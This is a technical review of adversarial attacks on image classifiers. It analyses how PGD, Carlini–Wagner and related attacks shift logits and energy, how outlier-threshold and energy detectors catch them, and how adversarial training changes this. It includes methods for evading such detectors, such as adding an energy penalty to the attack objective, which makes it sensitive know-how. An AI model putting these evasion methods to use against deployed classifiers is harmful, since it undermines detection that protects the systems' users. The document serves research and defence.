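Suppose nine clean pictures of radios have radio logits of 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19 and 22. The third value is Q₁ = 13 and the seventh is Q₃ = 17, so the interquartile range is 4. With k = 1.5, the usual choice for mild outliers, the threshold is 17 + 1.5 × 4 = 23. With k = 3, the usual choice for extreme outliers, it is 17 + 3 × 4 = 29. An attacked picture with a radio logit of 100 exceeds both thresholds, and one with a logit of 25 exceeds only the lower. One with a logit of 16 exceeds neither, and its logit is typical of a clean picture of a radio.

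The calculation uses only the order of the logits and the values at two positions, so it doesn't assume a bell curve or any other distribution. It also tolerates odd training pictures. If the highest logit were 60 instead of 22, both quartiles and both thresholds would stay the same, but a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would rise from 26 to 66.

Because the threshold doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of logits, k doesn't correspond to a known false positive rate. If the logits were normally distributed, 0.35% of clean pictures would exceed the threshold at k = 1.5, and about one in a million at k = 3. The table shows the measured percentages of clean pictures flagged.

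| Value of k | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest k with no false positives | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

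At k = 3, the CIFAR-10 network flagged hundreds of times more clean pictures than expected under a normal distribution, though still only 7 in 10,000. For the last row, Ozbulak and colleagues chose k so that neither the training nor the test pictures produced a false positive. The zero rate on those pictures is therefore guaranteed, and new pictures could still exceed the threshold.

### How much the threshold catches

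Detection is harder to judge, because Ozbulak and colleagues measured a range of logits instead of counting the attacked pictures caught. For each class they found the highest logit that any attack produced, z*_c, and calculated the share of the range from zero to z*_c that lies above the threshold:

D = (1/M) Σ_c (z*_c − T_c) / z*_c

where M is the number of classes. With the smallest k that gave no false positives, D was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10, and 75%, 79% and 89% on ImageNet with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. They describe D as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but this would hold only if attacked logits were spread evenly over the range. In the radio example, a threshold of 29 and a strongest attack of 100 give D = 71%. If 499 of 500 attacked pictures had logits of 20 and one had a logit of 100, the detector would catch just one of them, or 0.2%.

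They report that Carlini–Wagner reached higher logits than BIM on all three datasets, but they give no separate D for each attack. They link the larger D on ImageNet to its higher resolution, which gives an attack more pixels to change. But the networks also differed between datasets, and the three ImageNet results show that the network affects D too.

The excess grows with the size of the attack in newer measurements that use ordinary pixel bounds. For *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran 10-step PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks and compared the energies of clean and attacked pictures. They treated clean pictures as the positives, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked pictures usually had lower energy, and hence higher logits.

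| Pictures compared with clean ones | Energy AUROC | Softmax AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, bound 2/255 | 0.366 | 0.370 |
| PGD, bound 4/255 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| PGD, bound 8/255 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.853 | 0.853 |

At the largest bound, the attacked picture had the lower energy in about 98% of pairs, so an upper threshold could work well. At the smallest bound, this fell to 63%. Softmax confidence ranked the pictures almost identically, which suggests that saturation hides much less here than in the radio example. In the last two rows, foreign pictures usually had lower logits than clean ones, and a detector that flags only high logits would accept nearly all of them.

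It would also miss attacks that stop as soon as they succeed. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) attacked networks trained to resist attacks, using FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. On every network, the top two logits were at most 1.64 apart for 99% of the attacked pictures, and on most networks that limit was below 0.2. A test for small gaps would catch these pictures, but it would also flag clean ones that lie near a decision boundary.

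Ozbulak and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the upper threshold can stay below it. Doing so barely lowers the network's confidence. With the radio threshold at 29, an attacked picture could have a radio logit of 20 and 999 other logits of 5, and the network would still classify it as a radio with a probability of 0.9997.

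## Nine attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier

The studies that found lower logits after an attack used different networks, pictures and attacks from those that found higher ones, so any of these differences could explain the disagreement. In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) changed only the attack. They ran nine attacks on the same CIFAR-10 test pictures against one WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training. Some attacks lowered the energy, some raised it, and some barely changed it. Energy is close to minus the maximum logit, so the maximum logit can rise or fall in the same classifier depending on the attack.

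The network classified 94.78% of clean test pictures correctly. Mirza and colleagues let the attacks change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, except for Carlini–Wagner, where they limited the overall length of the perturbation. PGD and its variants ran for 20 steps and Carlini–Wagner for 200. Square, which searches at random and needs only the network's outputs, had 1,000 queries per picture.

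### Cross-entropy as a difference of two energies

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the log of the labelled class's probability. Writing out the softmax splits it into two parts:

L(x, y) = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Here y is the label, E(x) is the energy used so far, and E(x, y) = −z_y is the joint energy, where z_y is the labelled class's logit. The loss can't be negative, because the log of the summed exponentials is at least as large as any single logit.

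An untargeted attack raises this loss, which it can do by lowering the true class's logit, which raises E(x, y), or by raising the log-sum-exp, which lowers E(x). A targeted attack replaces y with the target t and lowers the loss. It can do this by raising the target's logit or by lowering the log-sum-exp, which raises E(x). Mirza and colleagues therefore predicted that untargeted attacks would lower the energy E(x) and targeted attacks would raise it.

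The formula alone doesn't guarantee either result, because changing one logit affects both terms. On a confident clean picture, the true class's logit makes up nearly all of the log-sum-exp. With the logits (12, 4, −8) again and class 1 correct, lowering the first logit to 8 helps an untargeted attack by raising the loss slightly, from 0.0003 to 0.018, but it moves the energy in the wrong direction, up from −12.00 to −8.02. The energy can fall below its clean value only after another class's logit reaches about the true class's original value.

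### Before and after the label changes

The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the labelled class. An untargeted attack uses these gradients to raise the loss for the true label, and a targeted attack uses them to lower the loss for its target label. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, both attacks push the true logit down and the wrong logit up by nearly equal amounts. The strength of this push differs greatly between the two attacks and changes as each attack proceeds.

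The table follows the example along this path, as if the logits could move freely. The last two columns give the size of the push on the wrong class's logit.

| Stage | Logits | Mean | Energy | Untargeted push | Targeted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (12, 4, −8) | 2.67 | −12.00 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| On the boundary | (8, 8, −8) | 2.67 | −8.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just past it | (6, 10, −8) | 2.67 | −10.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
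| Well past it | (0, 16, −8) | 2.67 | −16.00 | 1.00 | 0.0000001 |

The energy first rises and then falls. At the decision boundary, the top two classes both have a logit of 8, which is lower than the top logit of the clean image. Past the boundary, the wrong class's logit reaches 16, higher than the true class's ever was. Stopping the attack at the second row would therefore suggest that attacks lower the maximum logit, while stopping at the fourth would suggest that they raise it.

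The untargeted push is weakest on the clean picture and approaches its maximum of 1 after the attack has succeeded. The loss has no stopping point there, because the true class's probability can always get smaller. A targeted attack's push starts strong and fades as the target's probability nears 1, so further steps improve its loss much less.

But PGD and BIM use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so even a gradient of one ten-millionth moves the pixel by a whole step. Small gradients therefore don't stop a targeted PGD or BIM attack, at least until rounding makes them exactly zero. This probably explains why the targeted BIM attacks that Ozbulak and colleagues ran for 100 steps kept raising the winning logit after confidence had reached 100%. However, targeted attacks don't always end with a higher energy than clean pictures.

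The mean logit is the same in every row because the slopes add up to zero, so the loss doesn't directly push the mean up or down. In a real network the logits can't move freely, and if the pixel changes that lower the true logit by 1 also raise the wrong one by 2, the mean goes up. The higher mean logits that PGD produced on ImageNet photographs must have arisen this way.

### The measured energies

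The results for the nine attacks were as follows.

| Attack | What it seeks | Energy compared with clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | A higher loss for the true class | Much lower, with almost no overlap |
| TRADES attack | Probabilities unlike those for the clean picture | Much lower |
| APGD | The same as PGD, with a step size that adjusts itself | Lower, with a little overlap |
| APGD-T | A chosen wrong class | Higher |
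| APGD-DLR | A larger ratio between two logit gaps | Nearly unchanged |
| FAB | The smallest change that alters the label | Higher |
| Square | A wrong class, by random search | Nearly unchanged |
| Carlini–Wagner | A small perturbation with a chosen logit margin | Nearly unchanged |
| Targeted Carlini–Wagner | The same, for a chosen class | Nearly unchanged |

PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. It lowered the true class's logit and raised another class's far above the usual maximum logit for clean images. The energy depended strongly on the number of steps. In further tests with up to 50 steps on three smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the energy fell much less on the deeper networks than on the shallowest. On CIFAR-100, it fell to about −50 on all three.

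The cleanest comparison is between APGD and APGD-DLR, which use the same search procedure with different losses. APGD uses cross-entropy. The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, is

DLR = (max_{k≠y} zₖ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit leaves this ratio unchanged, and so does doubling them all. The attack therefore can't improve its score just by making the logits larger, and its energies stayed close to the clean ones. The choice of loss was enough to remove most of the shift.

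Carlini–Wagner is similar, since widening the gap between two logits beyond the chosen margin no longer lowers its loss. It is harder to compare directly with PGD because it limits the perturbation differently.

The result for APGD-T fits the prediction for targeted attacks, but possibly for another reason. Most of the attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard test suite, which by default runs APGD-T with a targeted version of the DLR loss. If Mirza and colleagues kept that setting, the attack had no cross-entropy term to raise the energy. The energy could instead have risen because of the boundary's position. The target class usually starts with a lower logit than the runner-up, so the true logit has to fall further before the two meet. In the example, the first and second logits would meet at 8, but the first and third would meet at 2.

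The TRADES attack, named after a training method that uses it, raises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacked picture's probabilities are from the clean picture's. It lowered the energy about as much as PGD did, but the network still classified about a third of the pictures correctly. The true class's logit had gone up on those pictures.

The gradient with respect to the attacked picture's logits suggests how that can happen. It is p* − p, where p* and p are the attacked and clean probabilities. The attack begins with a little random noise. If the noise makes the true class slightly more probable, the gradient for that class is positive, and the attack makes the network even more confident in the right answer. Low energy alone therefore doesn't mean that an attack has succeeded.

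### When the label changes but the energy does not

Mirza and colleagues report that the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack worked by lowering the competing logit, usually the true class's, rather than raising the target's. This seems to support suppression. In a small group of images, the true-class logit stayed close to what it looks like for clean images, which they attribute to randomly chosen targets that were hard to reach.

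Their energy measurements suggest the opposite. With ten classes and energy E, the maximum logit always lies between −E − 2.3 and −E. If an attack leaves a picture's energy unchanged, the maximum logit can change by at most 2.3. A target logit that started 8 below the maximum and became the new maximum must then have risen by at least 5.7. If the attack had only lowered the true logit, the maximum would have dropped to the target's original level and the energy would have risen by about 8.

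The nearly unchanged energies therefore imply that the targets' logits rose too, unless they had started close to the top. The histograms don't show which happened, because they compare groups rather than individual pictures. They also cover a range of 60 units, so a rise of a few units wouldn't stand out.

An earlier experiment separates the two effects better, although it was designed to evade a detector. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi, 2023) found that PGD lowered the energy on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Beadini and Masi used this to flag pictures as attacks when their energy was below a threshold, the reverse of the usual test for foreign pictures. On CIFAR-10 the test caught 98.4% of PGD pictures with 1.6% false alarms, and 85.5% of APGD pictures with 1.2%. It needs no training beyond choosing a threshold,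 but it would miss most of the attacks in the table that don't lower the energy.

To get past the detector, they added a multiple λ of the energy to the attack's objective:

L(x*, y) + λE(x*) = E(x*, y) + (λ − 1)E(x*)

At λ = 1 the energy term cancels, so the objective depends only on the true class's logit. The attack used λ = 1.2, which penalises a high log-sum-exp. Raising a wrong class's logit therefore never improves the objective, and lowering one helps slightly.

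The attack still reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 0%, though it needed slightly more steps than PGD. The energies largely overlapped with those of clean images and hardly changed with the number of steps. By the same arithmetic as before, the winning wrong class's logit typically ended up near the true class's original logit, so it must have risen even though the objective discouraged this. This is probably because classes share features, so pixel changes that remove evidence for one class add evidence for another.

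### One step or many

The newest measurements come from the same group's *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It dropped FAB and added FGSM and Diff-PGD, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to make attacked images look more natural. The many-step attacks on cross-entropy or the Kullback–Leibler divergence again lowered the energy, and Diff-PGD showed a similar pattern. The energy under Carlini–Wagner and APGD-DLR was nearly unchanged or slightly higher.

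FGSM raised the energy, although it uses the same loss as PGD. Mirza and colleagues suggest that a single step is too coarse a way to maximise the loss. A possible, more specific explanation, based on the path in the table, is that one step moves many pictures to the boundary or a little past it, where the logits are lower than on clean pictures.

The path also fits the attacked digits that Aigrain and Detyniecki measured. Their average maximum logit rose from DeepFool to FGSM to BIM but stayed below the clean average. BIM seems to have raised the logit only part of the way back to the clean level. A longer attack or a larger pixel limit might have raised it above that level, as PGD did on CIFAR-10. The path doesn't explain why Kang and colleagues found larger activations than normal on digits attacked with FGSM.

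PGD moves images to lower energy, which means higher logits. The 2025 paper describes this move as a decrease in overall confidence, but the decrease is in the probability of the correct class, and the classifier can still be very confident in a wrong label.

Mirza and colleagues note that if −E is read as an unnormalised log-density, the network assigns PGD pictures a higher density than real photographs. They add that this is true only of the model's density, because such attacks are known to leave the distribution of real pictures. Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier how common each picture is, so low energy here may mean little more than a very large logit for one class.

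### Networks trained on attacked pictures

All these networks had ordinary training. Adversarial training, the most reliable general defence against small perturbations, creates attacked versions of the training pictures during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) tracked the joint energy, E(x, y), during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each attack raised this energy, meaning that it lowered the correct class's logit, and the weight update that followed lowered the energy again. This flattened the energy around the real pictures.

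Adversarial training also changes the logits on clean inputs. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with ordinary and adversarial training. The maximum logits had a high average and a nearly symmetric distribution after ordinary training, but after adversarial training most were low, with a long tail of high values. The gap between the top two logits was also smaller after adversarial training, with a distribution that peaked at zero and few gaps above 5.

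A cut-off chosen on an ordinary network would therefore be useless on one of these, where a low maximum logit is normal. Training and test pictures can differ even within one network. Late in adversarial training, the maximum logits on training pictures became high and nearly symmetrically distributed, while those on test pictures stayed skewed. A threshold set from training pictures, as in the quartile rule that Ozbulak and colleagues used, could then be too high for test pictures.

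The ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 94.5% of clean pictures and 0% of attacked ones, while the adversarially trained network, despite its smaller gaps, scored 74.0% and 41.5%. Within the adversarially trained network, pictures with large gaps were much harder to attack than those with small gaps. In the ordinary network, a large gap gave no such protection. The size of a gap is informative only relative to how far an attack can move the logits, and adversarial training reduces that distance.

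Seguin and colleagues also tested whether the low, skewed logits are what makes a network robust. They trained new "student" networks on clean pictures to copy a teacher's logits. A student that copied an adversarially trained teacher classified 30.4% of attacked pictures correctly. They then kept that teacher's logit values but assigned them to classes in the order that an ordinary network had ranked them. The student's accuracy on attacked pictures fell to 0%, so robustness also depends on which class gets which value. Students needed the correct order of the top seven classes to keep 99% of the robustness they could otherwise copy.

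The shifts caused by attacks shrink along with the logits. In 2024 Mirza and colleagues compared the energies of clean and attacked inputs on eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 49% to 71%. In the more robust networks, the differences were generally closer to zero and less spread out. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives averages for WideResNet-28-10, the same design that Mirza and colleagues attacked.

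| Training | Average energy difference | Accuracy under PGD, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06 |
| JEM, which also learns to generate pictures | 5.93 | 7.28 |
| SADA-JEM, a later version | 2.66 | 43.64 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 1.46 | 55.08 |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10 |
| EB-JDAT, the paper's own method | 0.89 | 66.12 |

The perfectly consistent order may be less surprising than it looks. The paper's histograms show the joint energy, and the averages probably use it too. If so, they measure how far the attack moved the true class's logit. An attack that barely lowers that logit will seldom change the label, so a small energy difference and high accuracy are almost the same finding. Using the joint energy would also explain why the paper describes attacked pictures as high-energy, even though Mirza and colleagues found that PGD lowers E(x).

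The follow-up tracked how energy changes when adversarial training fails, using the difference ΔE = E(x) − E(x*), which is positive when the attacked picture has the lower energy. A network trained with one-step attacks can lose all its resistance to PGD within a few epochs while getting better at resisting FGSM. ΔE rose sharply when this happened. A slower failure occurs in training with many-step attacks, where the network keeps improving on attacked training pictures but gets worse on attacked test pictures. In this case ΔE fell below zero, so the attacked training pictures had higher energies than the clean ones. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the state of the network as well as on the attack.

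To test whether large shifts contribute to these failures, Mirza and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

max(‖(ΔE(x), ΔE(x, y))‖ − γ, 0)

ΔE(x, y) is the same difference for the joint energy, and γ is a tolerance below which shifts are not penalised. In one-step training, the penalty applies only to images whose loss fell after the attack, a known sign that training is going wrong. The penalty raised accuracy on PGD images from 0% to 45.5% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a randomised form of FGSM.

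This is better evidence than a correlation because the training runs differed only in the penalty. But the penalty limits changes in both the true class's logit and the energy, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. A rival method, which adds stronger noise to the pictures before each attack, reached 48.1% without the energy penalty and only 48.3% with it.

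## Suppression and promotion measured region by region

The energy histograms don't show how an attack changed the logits of any one picture, and they don't distinguish between three claims about what attacks do. The weakest claim is that an attack lowers the true class's logit. Aigrain and Detyniecki proposed a stronger claim, that it lowers the logits of all the classes competing with the target. The rival claim is that it raises the target's logit. An attack can lower the true logit and raise the target's in the same picture, so evidence for one effect is not evidence against the other.

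Kaidi Xu and colleagues measured both effects within single images in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019). They looked for the parts of a perturbation that lower the true class's logit and the parts that raise the target class's logit, then tested attacks that could change only part of the image.

### One cell at a time

The team divided each picture into cells of 13 × 13 pixels. Starting from the attacked picture, they restored the original pixels in one cell, left the rest of the perturbation in place, and computed the logits again. If the true class's logit rises, the perturbation in that cell had been suppressing it. If the target's logit falls, the perturbation had been promoting it. For cell i, the two changes are

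aᵢ = max(z_true(x′ − δᵢ) − z_true(x′), ξ)

bᵢ = max(z_target(x′) − z_target(x′ − δᵢ), ξ)

where x′ is the attacked picture and δᵢ is the part of the perturbation inside the cell. The small positive number ξ replaces any change that is zero or negative. The promotion–suppression ratio is

rᵢ = log₂(bᵢ / aᵢ)

A ratio of 1 means the target's logit changed twice as much as the true class's, and −1 means it changed half as much. The team called a cell promotion-dominated if its ratio was above 1, suppression-dominated if it was below −1, and balanced in between.

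Suppose an attacked picture has a true logit of 6.0 and a target logit of 14.0. Restoring one cell raises the true logit by 0.4, to 6.4, and lowers the target logit by 1.6, to 12.4. Then r = log₂(1.6 / 0.4) = 2, so the cell is promotion-dominated. The cell's sensitivity is the sum of the two changes, 2.0, which is also how much the target's lead over the true class shrinks, from 8.0 to 6.0.

The floor ξ can distort both numbers. If restoring another cell lowers the true logit to 5.8 and the target's to 13.6, the perturbation there was raising both. With ξ = 0.01, the cell gets a very high ratio of 5.3 and a sensitivity of 0.41, although its perturbation added only 0.2 to the target's lead.

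The experiments covered 5,000 adversarial ImageNet examples, four attacks and two networks, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3. The images were 299 pixels wide, which gives 529 cells. All the attacks were designed to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. They included BIM (also called IFGSM), Carlini–Wagner and EAD, which resembles Carlini–Wagner but also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so it alters fewer pixels.

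*Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the fourth attack and the 13 × 13 cells. This attack adds up the length of the perturbation in each cell and keeps the total small, which favours leaving most cells untouched. When the target for an ostrich picture was "unicycle", Carlini–Wagner changed almost every cell, while the structured attack changed a region that matched the frame of a unicycle.

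Cells with larger perturbations tended to have higher sensitivity. The correlation was weakest for BIM, which changes nearly every pixel by a similar amount whether or not the pixel matters. When Carlini–Wagner made the network classify a picture of a badger as a computer, the changes in most cells mainly promoted the target class. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Mirza and colleagues attributed the success of the attack's targeted version mostly to a lower true logit. The 2019 study doesn't report what share of cells fell into each type across all the pictures, so the badger picture could be unusual.

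### Matching the cells to class evidence

A class activation map shows the local logits for one class, enlarged to the size of the image. PatchGuard uses these same local logits. The brightest regions of the map contribute most to that class's logit.

Xu's team compared these maps before and after the attack. In their examples, the attack weakened the brightest region of the true class's map and strengthened the brightest region of the target class's map. Suppression-dominated cells tended to lie where the clean picture had evidence for the true class, and promotion-dominated cells where the attacked picture had evidence for the target. For example, when the attack caused a Japanese spaniel to be classified as a bullfrog, the suppression was on the dog's face. Choosing "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer" as the target for the same picture moved the promotion-dominated cells. When bald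 eagles were classified as hens, the evidence for both classes was in the same place, and the cells there were balanced between suppression and promotion.

The attack creates much of the evidence in the attacked picture's map, so some of the match for the target is to be expected. The match for the true class is more informative because that map comes from the clean picture.

To measure the overlap over many pictures, the team marked the part of each map above its 70th percentile and calculated

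IS = ‖B ∘ δ‖ / ‖δ‖

where δ is the whole perturbation and B ∘ δ is the part inside the marked region. The score is 1 if the perturbation lies entirely in that region and 0 if it lies entirely outside. A perturbation spread evenly over the picture would score √0.3, or about 0.55, so a score of one half is no sign of a match. BIM had the lowest scores and the structured attack the highest, and two other methods of mapping class evidence gave similar results.

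### Confining the attack

Suppressing the true class does not seem to be enough for an attack to work well. Xu's team ran the structured attack on a picture of a flatworm, with "knot" as the target. The largest distortion in the map of the perturbation was 0.25 when the attack could change any part of the picture, and 1.2 when it could change only the region that contains the evidence for the true class. The team's explanation is that the unrestricted perturbation also promoted "knot", and the best place to do that was elsewhere in the picture.

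The smaller area probably doesn't fully explain the rise, although any restriction might make an attack harder. Confining an evenly spread perturbation to 30% of the picture, without changing its total length, would multiply the distortion in each cell by 1/√0.3, or about 1.8. The rise here was almost fivefold, and the structured attack usually leaves most of the picture unchanged even without the restriction.

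A second test, on all 5,000 pictures, also suggests that area is not the main problem. The team ranked the perturbed pixels by sensitivity, discarded the least sensitive ones, which together accounted for 30% of the total sensitivity, and reran each attack on the remaining pixels. The table gives the averages for ResNet-101. Each picture has 268,203 colour values, three per pixel.

| Attack | Values changed, unrestricted | Values changed, restricted | Perturbation length, unrestricted | Perturbation length, restricted |
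|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Structured | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The restricted Carlini–Wagner attack changed only 8% of the values, but its perturbation was 4% longer. The restricted BIM attack succeeded on 96.7% of pictures, although its largest change to any value doubled. The other three restricted attacks succeeded on every picture. An attack can therefore work in a small area if that area includes the right pixels. For the flatworm, the true class's region did not include enough of them.

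This is evidence against suppression alone, but it comes from one picture and one attack. A targeted attack also needs promotion more than an untargeted one does. Lowering only the true class's logit can only change the prediction to the runner-up, so unless "knot" was already second, the attack had to raise its logit or lower those of every class above it. An untargeted attack confined to the same region would be a fairer test of suppression. The maps are also an imperfect guide because they show where the evidence is in the last layer, and in a deep network, pixels well outside a region can change the features within it.

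Promotion alone is also inefficient. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples for ResNet-50 with each of several objectives. One objective only raised the target's logit, while another, cross-entropy, also pushed down the true logit. Each step changed the pixels by the same total amount under every objective. Cross-entropy took 55 steps on average to change the prediction to the target, compared with 80 for raising the target's logit alone, and produced a smaller perturbation.

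Lowering the true logit is probably the main reason for this advantage, but may not be the only one. Once the network's confidence drops, cross-entropy also lowers the logit of any other class with a substantial probability. The logit objective can also lower the true logit, as a side effect of changing features that the two classes share.

### Cells that work together

Restoring one cell at a time gives misleading results when the cells' effects depend on each other. Suppose perturbing either of two cells raises the target's logit by 4, and perturbing both raises it no further. If both are perturbed, restoring only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, although restoring both would lower the logit by 4. If the rise of 4 instead requires perturbing both cells, restoring either one removes all of it. Each cell is then credited with 4, and the total of 8 is twice the actual rise.

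The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids both errors. It averages how much each cell changes the result when added, over every possible order of adding the cells. In both examples, each cell gets 2, and the total is correct. The number of combinations doubles with every extra cell, so with 529 cells the exact calculation is impossible and researchers have to estimate the values from samples.

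Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, used Shapley values in two ways. The first was a systematic version of the restriction test. They divided the picture into an 8 × 8 grid, allowed the attack to change only some of the 64 regions, and measured how large the perturbation had to be. A region's Shapley value measures how much being able to change that region reduces the size of the perturbation needed. Since no attack can succeed without changing any pixels, they added a border around the picture that the attack could always change.

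The head and neck were the most valuable regions in a photograph of a bird. BIM and Carlini–Wagner relied on similar regions even when they spread their perturbations differently. On a scale where 1 means identical maps, the similarity between the two attacks was 0.68 to 0.76 for the regions' values and 0.47 to 0.67 for the size of the perturbation in each region. Each average covers only ten pictures. The results fit the finding by Xu's team that, for BIM, the size of the perturbation in a cell correlates only weakly with how much the cell matters.

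Wang and colleagues also grouped the pixels of each Carlini–Wagner perturbation into components whose members interact strongly. The interaction within a group is the group's Shapley value as a single player, minus the sum of its members' separate Shapley values. They started with blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and repeatedly merged neighbours that interacted strongly. The components often crossed the boundaries of recognisable objects. For example, one on a girl's portrait covered parts of the neck and hair and other areas that had no clear meaning.

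They then removed each component and checked whether the logit of the true class or the target class changed more. The table gives the percentage of components that mainly affected the true class, for networks with ordinary and adversarial training. The bird networks distinguished ten species, and the object networks were trained on PASCAL photographs.

| Pictures and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
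|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary | 62.8 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
| Birds, adversarial | 77.9 | 68.4 | 82.8 |
| Objects, ordinary | 34.9 | 43.8 | 31.6 |
| Objects, adversarial | 55.3 | 63.1 | 48.2 |

With ordinary training, neither suppression nor promotion dominates overall. Adversarial training shifted the balance towards the true class in all six comparisons, by 15 to 25 percentage points. The dataset mattered about as much as the training. The figure ranged from 32% to 83% under the same Carlini–Wagner attack, so the balance between suppression and promotion is not a fixed property of that attack.

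Two details of the method make these percentages less exact. The final comparison uses the absolute size of each change, so it would count a component that raised the true logit as suppressing it. It also removes the components one at a time, even though they come from Shapley values. This works well only if the components interact as weakly as the grouping is supposed to ensure.

### Which classes move

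Both methods record only the logits of the true class and the target class. They therefore provide evidence about true-class suppression and target promotion, but not about the claim that attacks lower the logits of all competing classes.

The CIFAR-10 statistics from Xuan and colleagues do cover every class. In the main text, 99.69% is the share of successful attacks in which the true class's logit fell furthest, but in a figure caption it is the share of true-class logits that were significantly suppressed. Both versions support true-class suppression, but neither rules out general suppression, because the other logits could have fallen too. The adversarial class's logit rose, which supports promotion, and the remaining logits hardly changed, which is stronger evidence against general suppression.

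Ordinary attacks typically produce this pattern, but an attack can succeed without it. Xuan and colleagues note that an attacker can avoid the pattern by adding a suitable penalty to the objective. In their experiments, such attacks took more computation and succeeded less often.

Rankings provide a less direct check on ImageNet. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, measured how far the true class fell among the thousand classes after an attack, using 10,000 photographs and four networks. DeepFool almost always swapped the top two classes and never pushed the true class below third place. Carlini–Wagner behaved similarly, but PGD often pushed the true class much further down. Their summary score, which rises as the true class falls further down the top hundred, was 0.02 for both DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on every network, and between 0.68 and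 0.83 for PGD.

If PGD lowered every logit except the adversarial class's by the same amount, the true class would finish second. It drops much further down the ranking, so its logit must have fallen relative to many others. The ranking can't show whether those other logits rose, stayed level or fell less. DeepFool's result doesn't help decide between the claims, because suppression, promotion or both can swap the top two classes.

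The most detailed account of these bystander classes comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A network has to fit its class weight vectors into a limited number of dimensions, so they often overlap. An attack from source class s to target class t that moves the feature vector along wₜ − wₛ changes the logit of any class k in proportion to

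wₖ · (wₜ − wₛ)

Suppose the source class has weights (1, 0) and the target class has weights (0, 1). The attack then changes the features by (−1, 1), which lowers the source's logit by 1 and raises the target's by 1. A bystander class with weights (0.71, 0.71) keeps the same logit because the two feature changes cancel. With weights (0.71, −0.71), its logit falls by 1.42, more than the source's, and with the opposite weights it rises by 1.42. Whether an attack suppresses a bystander therefore depends on how the bystander's weights overlap with those of the source and target.

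Stevinson and colleagues tested this on vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits. When an attack turned a truck into a car, it lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the logit for "ship", as the weights predicted. They estimated the actual change in each logit by multiplying the perturbation by the logit's slope with respect to the pixels, then correlated these estimates with the predicted changes. They left out the source and target classes, since including them would have overstated the agreement. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In the wider layer, the attacks had little effect on the logits of the other classes, which agrees with Xuan and colleagues' findings.

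The two-dimensional network was only 58.7% accurate on clean pictures, so few people would use it. But strong weight decay produced a similar result without a narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the decay, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the features' variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An attack could therefore move the bystanders by different amounts in two ordinary classifiers that have the same design but were trained with different weight decay. The formula still predicts that some bystanders will rise while others fall.

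## Channels and internal features under attack

An attack can only change the logits by changing activations, so suppression and promotion should also be visible inside the network. The penultimate layer is the simplest place to look because each channel's average activation affects each logit through a single weight.

### Channels that support or oppose a class

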